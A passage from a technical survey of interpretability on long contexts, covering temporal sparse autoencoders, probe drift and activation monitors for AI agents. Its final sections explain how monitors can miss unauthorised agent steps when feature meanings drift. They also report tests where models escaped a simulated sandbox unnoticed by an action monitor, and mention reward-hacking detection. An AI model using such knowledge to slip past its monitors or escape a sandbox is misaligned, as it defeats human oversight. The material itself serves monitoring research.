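Comparing cases within the same turn avoids this problem. The frozen probes of Kamiński and colleagues scored between 0.51 and 0.79 in this comparison. If these figures come from the same layers as the low ones, position explains the apparent reversal. The new probes scored between 0.76 and 0.86, but a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages reached 0.79, so these probes may have detected little beyond the wording.

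Any test over time should include both the position and wording baselines. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, another 2026 study, uses a simple position baseline for agents. It compares probes at turns 1, 3, 5 and 10 with a predictor that receives only the token's position, the logarithm of that position and the number of turns.

Text length can also affect a probe that combines many tokens into one score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes for cyberattack requests failed to generalise from short inputs to long ones. A probe that averages over tokens scores the same harmful passage lower when more harmless text surrounds it. If a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 1 per token and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.5 in a text of 200 tokens but 0.01 in a text of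 10,000. Probes that learned which tokens to weight more heavily instead fired too often on long inputs. Both failures can occur without any change in what the reading at a single token means, so researchers should compare readings at individual tokens before they attribute such failures to drift.

### Separate labels for early and late activity

Dictionary features need a different check, because nobody chose their concepts in advance. Researchers can collect the passages on which a feature is most active early in many sessions, do the same for late passages, and have someone who doesn't know which is which label each set. A judge then tests both labels on new passages from both stages. For the payment feature, the results would be:

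| Label | Correct firings, first half | Correct firings, second half |
|---|---|---|
| "The manager has authorised this payment" (early label) | 90% | 10% |
| "This payment still awaits the manager" (late label) | 10% | 90% |
| "The word 'approved'" | 100% | 100% |

If each label works only in its own half, the feature's meaning has probably drifted. Researchers should first check, however, whether a broader or narrower label, like the one in the last row, fits both halves and is still useful to them.

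The labels can also differ for reasons unrelated to a change of meaning. Passages from one stretch of text tend to get a more specific label, as with the topic features of Sun and colleagues. Labelling two random samples of early passages shows how much labels vary within the same period. The judge should also see passages where the feature does not fire, since a label can fit every passage where it does fire even if the feature misses most cases of the concept.

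A label can be accurate for the passages it came from and fail elsewhere without warning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) showed this by varying language instead of time, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet, and one converts exactly into the other, so the same sentence can appear in either script.

Karne selected features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose automatic labels described content. The table gives the share of cases in which such a feature was silent on another version of the sentence:

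| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. The selection favoured features that work in English and Russian, which explains some of that gap but can't explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts, where the features missed 1.35 times as many Cyrillic sentences as Latin ones. A manual check of some of the missed features found that their labels were largely accurate for the passages that activated them most.

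These results don't measure how often labels fail over time, because all the texts were single sentences. Karne also counted only how often a feature failed to fire when its concept was present, not how often its label was wrong when it fired. But the results suggest that a feature labelled from short English passages may often fail to fire on its concept when a session moves into another language, and perhaps into code or terminal output, even if the feature's meaning hasn't changed.

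### Steering at several points

Researchers can test whether a direction's effect has changed by steering copies of a session at several points and comparing each with an unsteered copy from the same point. They need a measure of the output, such as the odds that the model answers "yes", but they don't need to know whether the concept is present. They should start steering only where the copies branch off and measure the output immediately, before steered text builds up in the context.

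Odds are a better measure of steering's effect than probabilities. If a model already says "yes" with probability 0.99, that probability can barely rise, so a direction would seem to have lost its effect even if the effect were unchanged. Steering along random directions and asking several questions at each point show how much variation to expect. A successful check in one session doesn't carry over to others, since the effect of steering reversed after only one of the two conversations that Lampinen and colleagues tested.

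The length (norm) of the activation vectors can also distort the comparison. If an activation has length 100 early and 200 late, adding a vector of length 10 shifts it by 10% early but only 5% late. Transformers generally rescale activations before each layer processes them, so the added vector may have only about half the effect late. Scaling the added vector to a fixed fraction of each activation's length, as Xenos and colleagues did, corrects for this.

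The norm of an activation also affects readings. If a probe has the score w · x − 5 and a cut-off at zero, doubling the activation so that w · x rises from 4 to 8 moves the score from −1 to 3 and changes the classification. A dictionary feature with a threshold of 0.5 switches on when its input doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. But doubling all the activations at one point doesn't change their order along a direction, so it can't explain a negative margin.

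### Turnover among active features

A handoff should be visible as a change in which features are active. To check for one, researchers can copy a session at several points, add the same reference text to each copy, list the active features in each case and compute the overlap between the lists. This method requires a dictionary but no labels.

The overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline. In Karne's study, it averaged 0.63 between an English sentence and its English paraphrase, 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and 0.13 between English sentences and unrelated Russian ones. An overlap well below 1 is therefore normal even when the content is the same. Features that switch on and off near their thresholds lower the overlap further. Researchers can reduce this effect by counting a feature as active if it fires anywhere in a short passage.

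Low overlap only identifies candidates for a handoff. Confirming one requires knowing where the concept is present. Suppose feature A fires on 90% of the cases where the concept is present early in a session and 10% late, while feature B goes from 5% to 85%. If the concept is as common as before and is still present 90% of the time when A fires, it has been handed off to B and A's meaning has not drifted. If the concept is now absent most of the time when A fires, A's meaning has also drifted.

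A network can also keep an ability despite turnover. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained a network on 18 tasks in succession and repeatedly showed it the same test inputs. When training also included stored examples from earlier tasks, accuracy stayed at 95% or more on almost all of the tasks, yet the similarity between the network's early and late activity fell to 0.59. The weights were changing in this experiment, but an ability could also survive a large change in activity within a session.

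### A running test on spot checks

An agent's logs sometimes reveal whether a concept was present, for example whether a test run passed. Each such event allows a spot check of the probe. A few wrong readings in a row could be bad luck, so researchers need a rule for when to raise an alarm. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from 1954, adds up the evidence for a change and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses it to find the point where a model's reasoning becomes confident, gives the rule as

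S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + Z_i), with S_0 = 0

where Z_i is the logarithm of how likely observation i is after a change, divided by how likely it is before one. An alarm follows when S reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the probe is normally right in 90% of checks, and the researchers want to know if this falls to 50%, which is guessing. A correct reading then contributes log(0.5 / 0.9) = −0.59 and a wrong one contributes log(0.5 / 0.1) = 1.61. With h = 4, five checks might go like this:

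| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| S | 0 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 2.63 | 4.24 |

The alarm comes at the fifth check. If the probe has fallen to chance accuracy, S rises by about 0.51 per check on average, so an alarm takes roughly eight checks. If the readings have reversed and only 10% are right, it takes about three. While the probe is working normally, false alarms are on average at least e⁴ ≈ 55 checks apart. Raising h from 4 to 7 extends this to at least 1,097 checks, but detecting a fall to chance accuracy then takes about 14.

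These figures depend on three assumptions. The checks should contain equal numbers of true and false cases, because otherwise a change in base rates can alter the share of correct readings. They should also be independent, though checks a few steps apart may not be, and the assumed probabilities must be roughly right. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the moment a model starts making things up as the change to detect. A version of CUSUM that assumed bell-shaped distributions for 33 measurements had a delay of 41 tokens, which the paper attributes to that assumption. Labelled spot checks are simpler, since each is either right or wrong.

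Another approach is to run the test on raw scores, without labels. Scores may change with position for harmless reasons, so *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning*, also from 2026, compares each score only with reference scores from the same range of positions. This roughly corrects for position, but an alarm then means only that the scores are unusual.

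### Ground truth and live use

Research on data streams explains why scores alone aren't enough. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes real drift, a change in P(Y | X), from virtual drift, a change in P(X). If X is the feature's value and Y the concept, meaning drift is a kind of real drift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that without Y one can detect only changes that also affect X. The payment feature stayed just as active after the user redefined "approved", so monitoring its activity wouldn't reveal the change. Other features might respond to the user's announcement, but they wouldn't show which labels had become wrong.

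| Method | Ground truth needed | Can run during a session? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference questions | Correct answers, prepared in advance | Yes, on copies |
| Training and testing at every time | Labels at each point in many runs | No |
| Separate early and late labels | A judge who can recognise the concept | No |
| Steering at several points | None for the concept, but a measure of the output | Yes, on copies |
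| Overlap of active features | None | Yes |
| CUSUM on spot checks | The correct answer for each check | Yes, as answers arrive |

Reference questions and spot checks are the only methods that can show during a session that a reading has become wrong. Reference questions work for facts that someone can settle beforehand. For facts that arise during the session, such as whether the manager has authorised a particular payment, researchers need a record from outside the model, and they can't run the check until that record is available.

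## Can dictionaries be built that follow meaning through time?

Several research groups have trained dictionaries to take the order of a text into account. The resulting features can follow a topic or an event over many tokens, which standard features do poorly. But each feature still has a single direction and a single label, and none of the groups tested whether a label that is right at the start of a text is still right at the end.

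### Separating context from news

Temporal Feature Analysis is the method that Lubana and colleagues propose as an alternative to the independence prior. It treats each activation as the sum of two parts:

x_t ≈ D p_t + D n_t

Here D is the dictionary. The predicted code p_t comes from an attention module that combines earlier activations, and the novel code n_t describes what is left over. Training minimises

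Σ_t ‖x_t − D(p_t + n_t)‖² + sparsity penalty on n_t

The penalty applies only to n_t, so the independence prior covers only the new information. The predicted code can stay similar from one token to the next and use as many features as it needs. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even the new information may not be independent over time. The predicted code is also not strictly a prediction, since the module uses the current activation to choose which earlier activations to combine.

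On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructs activations about as well as standard SAEs do. The predicted code accounts for 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance by itself, while the novel code explains 64% to 66%. So the predicted code mostly captures what stays the same between tokens. Its similarity to the slowly changing part of the activations is 0.75, about twice that of standard SAEs.

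One test used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. "The old man the boat" seems to be about an old man until the reader realizes that "man" is the verb. GPT-5 generated 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues measured how similar the verb's code was to the codes of the subject and the object. These similarities hardly differed between the two kinds of sentence with the predicted code, but differed a lot with the novel code and with standard SAEs. Grouping words by their predicted codes also gave the correct reading of the sentence.

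This is weaker evidence of correct parsing than it seems. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" can't depend on "the boat", and the code at "man" can't contain the correction. Any code that changes little from word to word would also produce similarities that hardly vary between sentences.

A second test used 50 stories, also written by GPT-5, with clear boundaries between events. Predicted codes were much more similar for two tokens in the same event than for tokens in different events, whereas the other codes showed little similarity in either case. But tokens in the same event are usually closer together, so any slowly changing code would tend to show this pattern. A fairer test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some within an event and some across a boundary.

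The third test applied the dictionaries, which were trained on data from the base model, to a chat version of Gemma. Lubana and colleagues took the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations and reduced the codes to two dimensions. Only the predicted code cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. It also followed a much smoother path, with a tortuosity (a measure of how much a path winds) of about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the other codes. However, most excerpts contained a single exchange, with the user's tokens first, so position may explain part of the separation.

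Results on the word-grid task of Park and colleagues are harder to attribute to slowness, because the random walk moves to a new word at every step. The predicted code recovered the grid more clearly than the other codes. When Lubana and colleagues used the predicted code to move the model's last activation to another word's position, the model's predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words, which was not possible with any of the other codes.

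The method has practical drawbacks. In Llama models, the novel code sometimes ended up doing all of the reconstruction during training, until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK. In a deep layer of Llama this often happened eventually, and they suggest that standard SAEs may suit deep layers. The predicted code, which follows the context, is also dense, so it is harder to interpret feature by feature than the novel code. When Luo and colleagues trained the method on Gemma, the combined code had about 3,700 non-zero entries per token, only 20 of which came from the novel code. Lubana and colleagues could label novel features in the usual way, but they studied the predicted code as a whole.

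### Rewarding agreement between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep a sparse code at every token but divide the dictionary into two groups. The first 20% of features are for high-level content, such as the topic, and the rest are for low-level content, such as grammar. (The conference version of the paper by Lubana and colleagues also calls its method "Temporal SAE", although the two designs are quite different.)

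The high-level features have to reconstruct the activation roughly by themselves, and the full dictionary has to reconstruct it more accurately. A third term in the loss, a contrastive penalty like the one used for video, compares the high-level code z_t with the code at the preceding token:

−log [exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}) / Σ_j exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}^(j))]

where s is cosine similarity and j runs over all the pairs of neighbouring tokens in a training batch, most of which come from other texts. Suppose a batch has two pairs. If the code has a similarity of 0.9 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the other one, the penalty is 0.37. If the code is identical everywhere, both similarities are 1 and the penalty rises to log 2 ≈ 0.69.

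The comparison with other texts is necessary because a simpler penalty on the difference between neighbouring codes is zero for a code that never changes. *Slow and steady feature analysis* (2015) describes this problem for video. When Bhalla and colleagues tried the simpler penalty on Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes restricted to five features became 7 percentage points worse at identifying the subject of an exam question and 10 points worse at identifying which question a token came from.

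The full method explained 75% of the variance in Gemma's activations, as much as a comparable SAE without the contrastive term. Probes identified the subject and the question more accurately from its features than from the comparison SAE's, and parts of speech about equally well. Its high-level features also changed more smoothly. Smoothness was scored by each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower scores mean smoother changes. The high-level features scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the matching group in the comparison SAE.

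Bhalla and colleagues then joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active features mostly switched at the boundaries and were fairly steady between them. But some kept firing in later, unrelated passages, which the researchers attribute to the model retaining earlier context. The encoder has no memory, so something in the current activation must trigger these features.

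If this leakage causes a feature labelled "historical literature" to fire during the mathematics question, the feature no longer indicates the current passage's topic. It might still correctly indicate that historical literature appeared earlier, so whether its meaning has drifted depends, again, on the label.

The design assumes that any two tokens in a sequence have similar high-level content. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia article but often false for a long session in which the task changes. In practice, training depends less on this assumption because it compares only neighbouring tokens. If the topic changes once in 1,000 tokens, the change affects one of the 999 pairs. In a variant that compares each token with a random earlier one, fewer than 25 tokens back, it affects about a dozen. On Pythia, this variant was 11 points better at identifying the question but 10 points worse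 at identifying parts of speech.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steady features could be used to track significant changes in a model's behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

### How long a feature's signal lasts

Luo and colleagues first measured how long signals last in ordinary SAEs. For a feature with a direction d of length 1, they computed p_t = d · x_t, the part of the activation along that direction. The feature's persistence τ tokens after it fires is

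R(τ) = (average p, τ tokens after firing − overall average p) / (average p at firing − overall average p)

For example, if p averages 1 overall, 5 when the feature fires and 3 sixteen tokens later, then R(16) = (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Some persistence would occur in any text because neighbouring words belong to the same sentence. As a control, the researchers joined sentences from different documents, which kept each sentence intact but removed the shared topic. Persistence fell with token distance τ roughly as τ^−0.32 in real documents and as τ^−0.87 to τ^−0.92 in the shuffled ones. At these rates, the signal after 64 tokens is about 26% of its value after one token in a real document, compared with 2% to 3% in a shuffled one.

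Persistence alone doesn't show that the meaning has stayed the same. A second experiment bears more directly on whether directions are stable. Luo and colleagues tried to improve a standard SAE's reconstruction by adding feature values from τ tokens earlier:

new reconstruction = old reconstruction + W_dec(w ⊙ f_{t−τ})

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature value is multiplied by its own weight, so an earlier feature can contribute only along its own direction. Between 76% and 91% of the weights were positive at a distance of one token. They would probably have scattered around zero if directions changed their role every few tokens, because earlier values would then be a poor guide. The correction also reduced the error on new documents, while earlier values from shuffled documents gave no improvement.

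In a further test, each feature could also contribute along eight other directions. Choosing the directions most similar to its own helped more than choosing those of features that tend to fire nearby. The useful information from earlier tokens therefore lies mainly along a feature's own direction, which is evidence that directions are stable over short spans.

But the effect is very small. The correction removed at most 0.89% of the error at a distance of one token. In Gemma it removed about 0.40% at one token and 0.02% at 16. Some of this reduction may come from the flicker described above, since an earlier value could restore a feature that is still relevant but has fallen below its threshold. The experiment covers at most 32 tokens and measures reconstruction, so it can't show whether a label is still correct thousands of tokens later.

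### A memory for each feature

Persistent SAEs build this carry-over into the dictionary. A standard encoder produces a sparse activation a(t), and each feature has a state h(t) that combines it with the past:

h(t) = λh(t−1) + (1−λ)a(t)

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from these states. Here λ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999 that sets how slowly the feature fades. Training increases it when a feature's past helps with reconstruction. The table compares a fast and a slow feature with the same activation:

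| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation a(t) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast feature, λ = 0.1 | 9.00 | 9.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Slow feature, λ = 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.71 | 1.54 | 1.39 |

The fast feature follows the current token closely. The slow feature barely reacts to two tokens but then fades gradually. It would approach 10 if the activation continued.

Most features are fast. The median λ is about 0.13 in Pythia-160M and 0.34 in the much larger Pythia-12B. Even the slow features don't last long. The slowest example that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma, a feature for cosmology, has λ = 0.918. Its state halves in about eight tokens, and after 100 tokens only 0.02% of it is left. A feature like this can follow a subject for hundreds of tokens only if it fires repeatedly.

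On Gemma, Persistent SAEs explained 73% of the variance, the same as a standard SAE, while Temporal Feature Analysis explained only 62%. Lubana and colleagues had found Temporal Feature Analysis equal to standard SAEs, but they trained on twice as many tokens, which may account for some of the difference between the two results.

The slow features' states are very smooth. Luo and colleagues point out that this is partly by construction, because the formula multiplies each new activation by 1 − λ. On Gemma, the states had a smoothness score of 0.03, where lower is smoother. Without the memory, the same features scored 0.26, which is less smooth than a standard SAE's 0.14.

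The comparison also casts some doubt on the split between high-level and low-level features in Temporal SAEs. When Luo and colleagues trained one on Pythia-160M, its high-level features were less smooth than its low-level ones (0.18 against 0.11, where lower is smoother). Bhalla and colleagues had found the opposite (0.09 against 0.17). The measure R(τ) didn't clearly separate the two groups either.

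The slow states respond when the subject changes. In one text made from four exam subjects, the average similarity between tokens was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. Without the memory, the difference was only 0.03.

Simple averaging can achieve much of this. The researchers added a memory with λ = 0.9 to every feature of an already trained standard SAE. A probe on all its features then identified the subject with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. But reconstruction became much worse, explaining at most 33% of the variance. Dokme and Vishwanath had a similar problem in video, where smoothing after training destroyed information about actions. The Persistent SAE does better at concentrating information about the subject in a few features. A probe on its slowest 1% of features had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for a random 1% of the averaged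 features.

Slow features were harder to label than fast ones. Their labels scored 0.79 on an automatic test of how well a label predicts activity, compared with 0.89 for fast features. The test used activations from before the memory was applied, so it didn't check what the states mean. Luo and colleagues also used slow features to detect malicious instructions in agents' transcripts, as the next section discusses.

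### One description for a whole turn

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson leave the SAE's design unchanged and alter only its input. They average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the model, and train the SAE to reconstruct that average:

x̄ = (1/T) Σ_t x_t

loss = ‖x̄ − decoder(encoder(x̄))‖²

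where T is the number of tokens in the turn. Details that vary from word to word largely cancel out, and properties of the whole turn remain. The researchers used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a collection of real chats. Each turn gets about 128 active features, however long it is.

They also built a nested version, in which half of the features learn to reconstruct turn averages and the full dictionary learns to reconstruct single tokens. The table gives the squared error divided by the average squared length of the activations:

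| Design | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged SAE | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Standard SAE | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested SAE | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged SAE does worse on single tokens than always guessing zero, which would give an error of 1. The nested version does nearly as well as the better specialist on each task.

Turn-averaged features can capture properties that a standard SAE misses. In one example, the model said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The active turn-averaged features included one for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle and one for confidently stating incorrect facts. The standard SAE's features covered digits and numerical reasoning but not the mistake.

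This doesn't necessarily mean that the feature detects errors. If the model nearly always gets such puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzles themselves would get the same label. Giving the SAE a correct answer to the same puzzle would help distinguish an error feature from a puzzle feature.

Der and colleagues also examined a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. They estimated which earlier features had contributed to the final output. With turn-averaged features, they could trace the output back through a feature for jailbreak prompts, which try to override a model's safety rules. The standard SAE had no specific feature for such prompts, and the trace led to unrelated features, such as those for chemical names.

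The researchers picked these examples by hand, but larger comparisons support the general pattern. A language model judge compared lists of feature labels with a summary of the turn and preferred the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of pairings. The turn-averaged features captured specific details less well. When the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten from the labels alone, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% of the time with the standard SAE's most strongly active features.

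### Assumptions, cost and training length

| Design | Main assumption | Extra cost compared with a standard SAE | Text processed together in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Context predicts part of each activation, and the rest is independent | About 1.07 billion parameters for 16,384 features | 256 tokens in the comparison by Luo and colleagues |
| Temporal SAE | High-level content stays similar between neighbouring tokens | A second activation for each token, so smaller batches fit in memory | 2 tokens |
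| Persistent SAE | Each feature fades at a constant rate | One number per feature | 256 tokens |
| Turn-averaged SAE | One set of features can describe a turn | None, but it can't reconstruct single tokens | One turn, about 170 tokens on average |

A dictionary trained on a few hundred tokens at a time has no direct way to learn from changes that take thousands, even if the language model has processed much more text. For Persistent SAEs, longer training sequences made little difference within the range that Luo and colleagues tried. Increasing their length from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median λ in Pythia-160M from 0.122 to 0.151.

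Der and colleagues applied their SAE to much longer texts, averaging whole documents of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, and still found features for the documents' main topics. But a single average can't show change within a document, so averaging successive sections separately would be more useful for that.

### How steadiness can hide a change

All four designs can show that a text's content has changed. At a boundary between topics, Persistent SAEs move to a different state and Temporal SAEs activate different features. In Temporal Feature Analysis, the novel code highlights sudden shifts in a story. Turn-averaged SAEs produce a separate list of features for each turn, and nothing in their training makes successive lists alike. But these are changes in which features are active, and none of the training objectives includes the information needed to check what an active feature indicates.

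Rewarding steadiness can even produce a feature whose meaning drifts. Suppose the activations in the first half of a session point in direction A, and those in the second half point in direction B, 20° away. An accurate dictionary has a feature for each direction and switches between them halfway through. The codes on either side of the switch share no active features, so a Temporal SAE's contrastive penalty would be high there. A single feature midway between A and B would avoid this penalty. It is 10° from each direction, so its reconstruction error is sin² 10°, or about 3% of the activation's squared length.

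If the penalty outweighs this small error, training will favour the single feature. That feature's activity will be perfectly steady even though it indicates A early in the session and B later. The risk should be greatest for similar concepts that often alternate, since a rare switch affects few training pairs. *TA-SAE* addresses a similar problem in image generators under the name temporal polysemanticity.

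*Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015) found a related trade-off for images, where features pushed harder to change slowly lost information needed to tell images apart. The study instead required features to respond systematically to the camera's movements. A dictionary for language could similarly learn how features should change after certain events, such as a new speaker or a redefined word.

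The other designs don't explicitly reward steadiness, but they can blur a change. In Temporal Feature Analysis, the predicted code is a weighted average of earlier codes, so it may be slow to reflect something new. In a Persistent SAE, a feature with λ = 0.9 retains more than half of its state for six tokens after it stops firing, and during that time it indicates what the text was recently about. Averaging over a turn can cancel out opposite values. If a truth direction reads +2 in the first half of a message and −2 in the second half, its average is 0, the same as for a message with no signal.

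None of these designs would help with the payment session, where the user redefines "approved" halfway through. A steadier feature for the word would be no better at indicating whether the manager has authorised a payment.

Temporal Feature Analysis might help if people read its two codes together. Let a be +1 when a request says "approved" and −1 when it says "closed". Let c be +1 under the original definitions and −1 under the new ones. Apart from the clerks' mistakes, the manager has authorised the payment exactly when

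a × c = +1

The novel code could supply a, and the predicted code might supply c if the model tracks the announcement. A linear probe on a and c can't compute their product, so the reader would need a rule that explicitly combines them. Researchers could fit such a rule on sessions with various definitions and test it on sessions with new ones. If the rule worked, the label "authorised" would apply to the combination of word and context, and it could stay correct after the word's meaning changed.

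## What does this mean for monitoring agents on long tasks?

A monitor built on a probe or a dictionary feature is only as reliable as the feature's label. If the label becomes wrong partway through an agent's task, the monitor may miss dangerous steps or flag harmless ones.

### From activations to an alarm

At each token or step t, an activation monitor takes a score s_t from a probe or a dictionary feature. It then pools the scores into one number, such as their average or maximum. If that number exceeds a cut-off, the monitor raises an alarm, which might block the agent's next action or call in a person. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model earns a high reward by cheating at its task.

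Developers normally choose the direction, the pooling rule and the cut-off before the run. The cut-off sets the balance between missed detections and false alarms. In their probes for Google's Gemini models, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

Internal readings matter more now because other evidence about agents is getting weaker. Many monitors are language models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening. In the technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

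*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article about the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try.

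OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. An activation monitor can work without written reasoning, but it depends on its features keeping their meaning.

### An episode of 1,000 steps

In a hypothetical episode, an agent takes 1,000 steps to move a company's database to a new server. Ten of the 500 steps in each half go beyond what the user authorised, so the base rate stays the same. A probe scores each step 8 or 0, and a score above 5 raises an alarm. In the first half, it gives an 8 to nine of the ten unauthorised steps and to five of the 490 authorised ones.

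The table shows what might happen in the second half. Here s is the score the probe would have given if nothing had changed.

| Probe in the second half | New score | Unauthorised steps caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | s | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Weakened | s / 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Reversed, low scores | −s | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Reversed, high scores | 8 − s | 1 | 9 | 485 |
| Concept handed off | 8 on one unauthorised step, otherwise 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

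The weakened probe is an example of activation drift. Its high scores have fallen from 8 to 4, and lowering the cut-off to 3 restores the original performance. If the scores had also become noisier, changing the cut-off might not have restored it.

Lowering the cut-off can't fix the reversed probe with low scores, because nine of the unauthorised steps now score −8 and a cut-off low enough to catch them would flag every step. The reversed probe with high scores is just as wrong, but its 485 false alarms would quickly show that something had broken. After the handoff, the one remaining alarm is correct, and most of the unauthorised steps activate a feature that nobody is monitoring.

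In three of the four failures, the monitor raises almost no alarms in the second half of the episode, just as it would if the agent were behaving well. Checking the alarms wouldn't reveal the failure. With the weakened probe, all 14 alarms in the episode come from the first half, and nine of them are correct, the same share as before the change. To discover the failure, someone has to examine steps that raised no alarm.

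Averaging over the episode can hide the change too. Suppose that the monitor averages all 1,000 scores and flags the episode if the result is above 0.15:

| Episode | Average score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised steps, probe unchanged | 0.08 | No |
| 20 unauthorised steps, probe unchanged | 0.22 | Yes |
| Probe weakened halfway | 0.17 | Yes |
| Concept handed off halfway | 0.12 | No |
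| Probe reversed halfway, low scores | 0.00 | No |
| Probe reversed halfway, high scores | 4.00 | Yes |

With the weakened probe, the high scores in the first half bring the average to 0.11, and the halved scores in the second half lift it over the cut-off. A test that records only whether each episode was flagged would count this as a success, even though no unauthorised step in the second half triggered an alarm by itself. With the low-scoring reversal, the two halves cancel out and the episode looks cleaner than one without any unauthorised steps. Taking the maximum instead of the average has a similar weakness, because one high early score flags the episode whatever happens later. Researchers who test a monitor should therefore count its misses and false alarms separately for each stage of an episode.

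### Long prompts to Gemini

The most detailed public evidence on monitors and long inputs comes from the January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and artificial multi-turn conversations. For the long tests, they added a request to large amounts of code, at the start, at the end or just before the last block. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

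The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens should count most. The rolling attention probe does this within every ten-token window and keeps the highest result. MultiMax takes the highest token score for each of several learned directions and adds up those scores.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, multi-turn |
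|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

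The multi-turn false alarms come from conversations about security that never become malicious.

In these results, the attention probe missed most of the attacks and raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts, whereas Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes fire too often on long inputs. The probe's weights have to add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so each additional token reduces the share that a harmful passage receives. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have a raw weight of e⁸ ≈ 2,981 and every other token has a weight of 1. The harmful tokens receive 97% of the total weight when there are 990 other tokens, but 3% when there are 900,000.

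The rolling attention probe avoids this because its window stays at ten tokens however long the prompt is. But because it takes the maximum over all windows, a longer prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a prompt with 1,000 windows would cause one 0.1% of the time, and a prompt with 900,000 windows would cause one 59% of the time. This may be why MultiMax, which can react to a single token, flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts.

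Failures on multi-turn attacks were harder to fix than failures on long inputs. The rolling attention probe still missed about a quarter of these attacks, even though its training had included similar conversations. Their malicious purpose becomes clear only over several turns, so ten consecutive tokens may not contain enough evidence of it.

### Dilution, pooling or drift?

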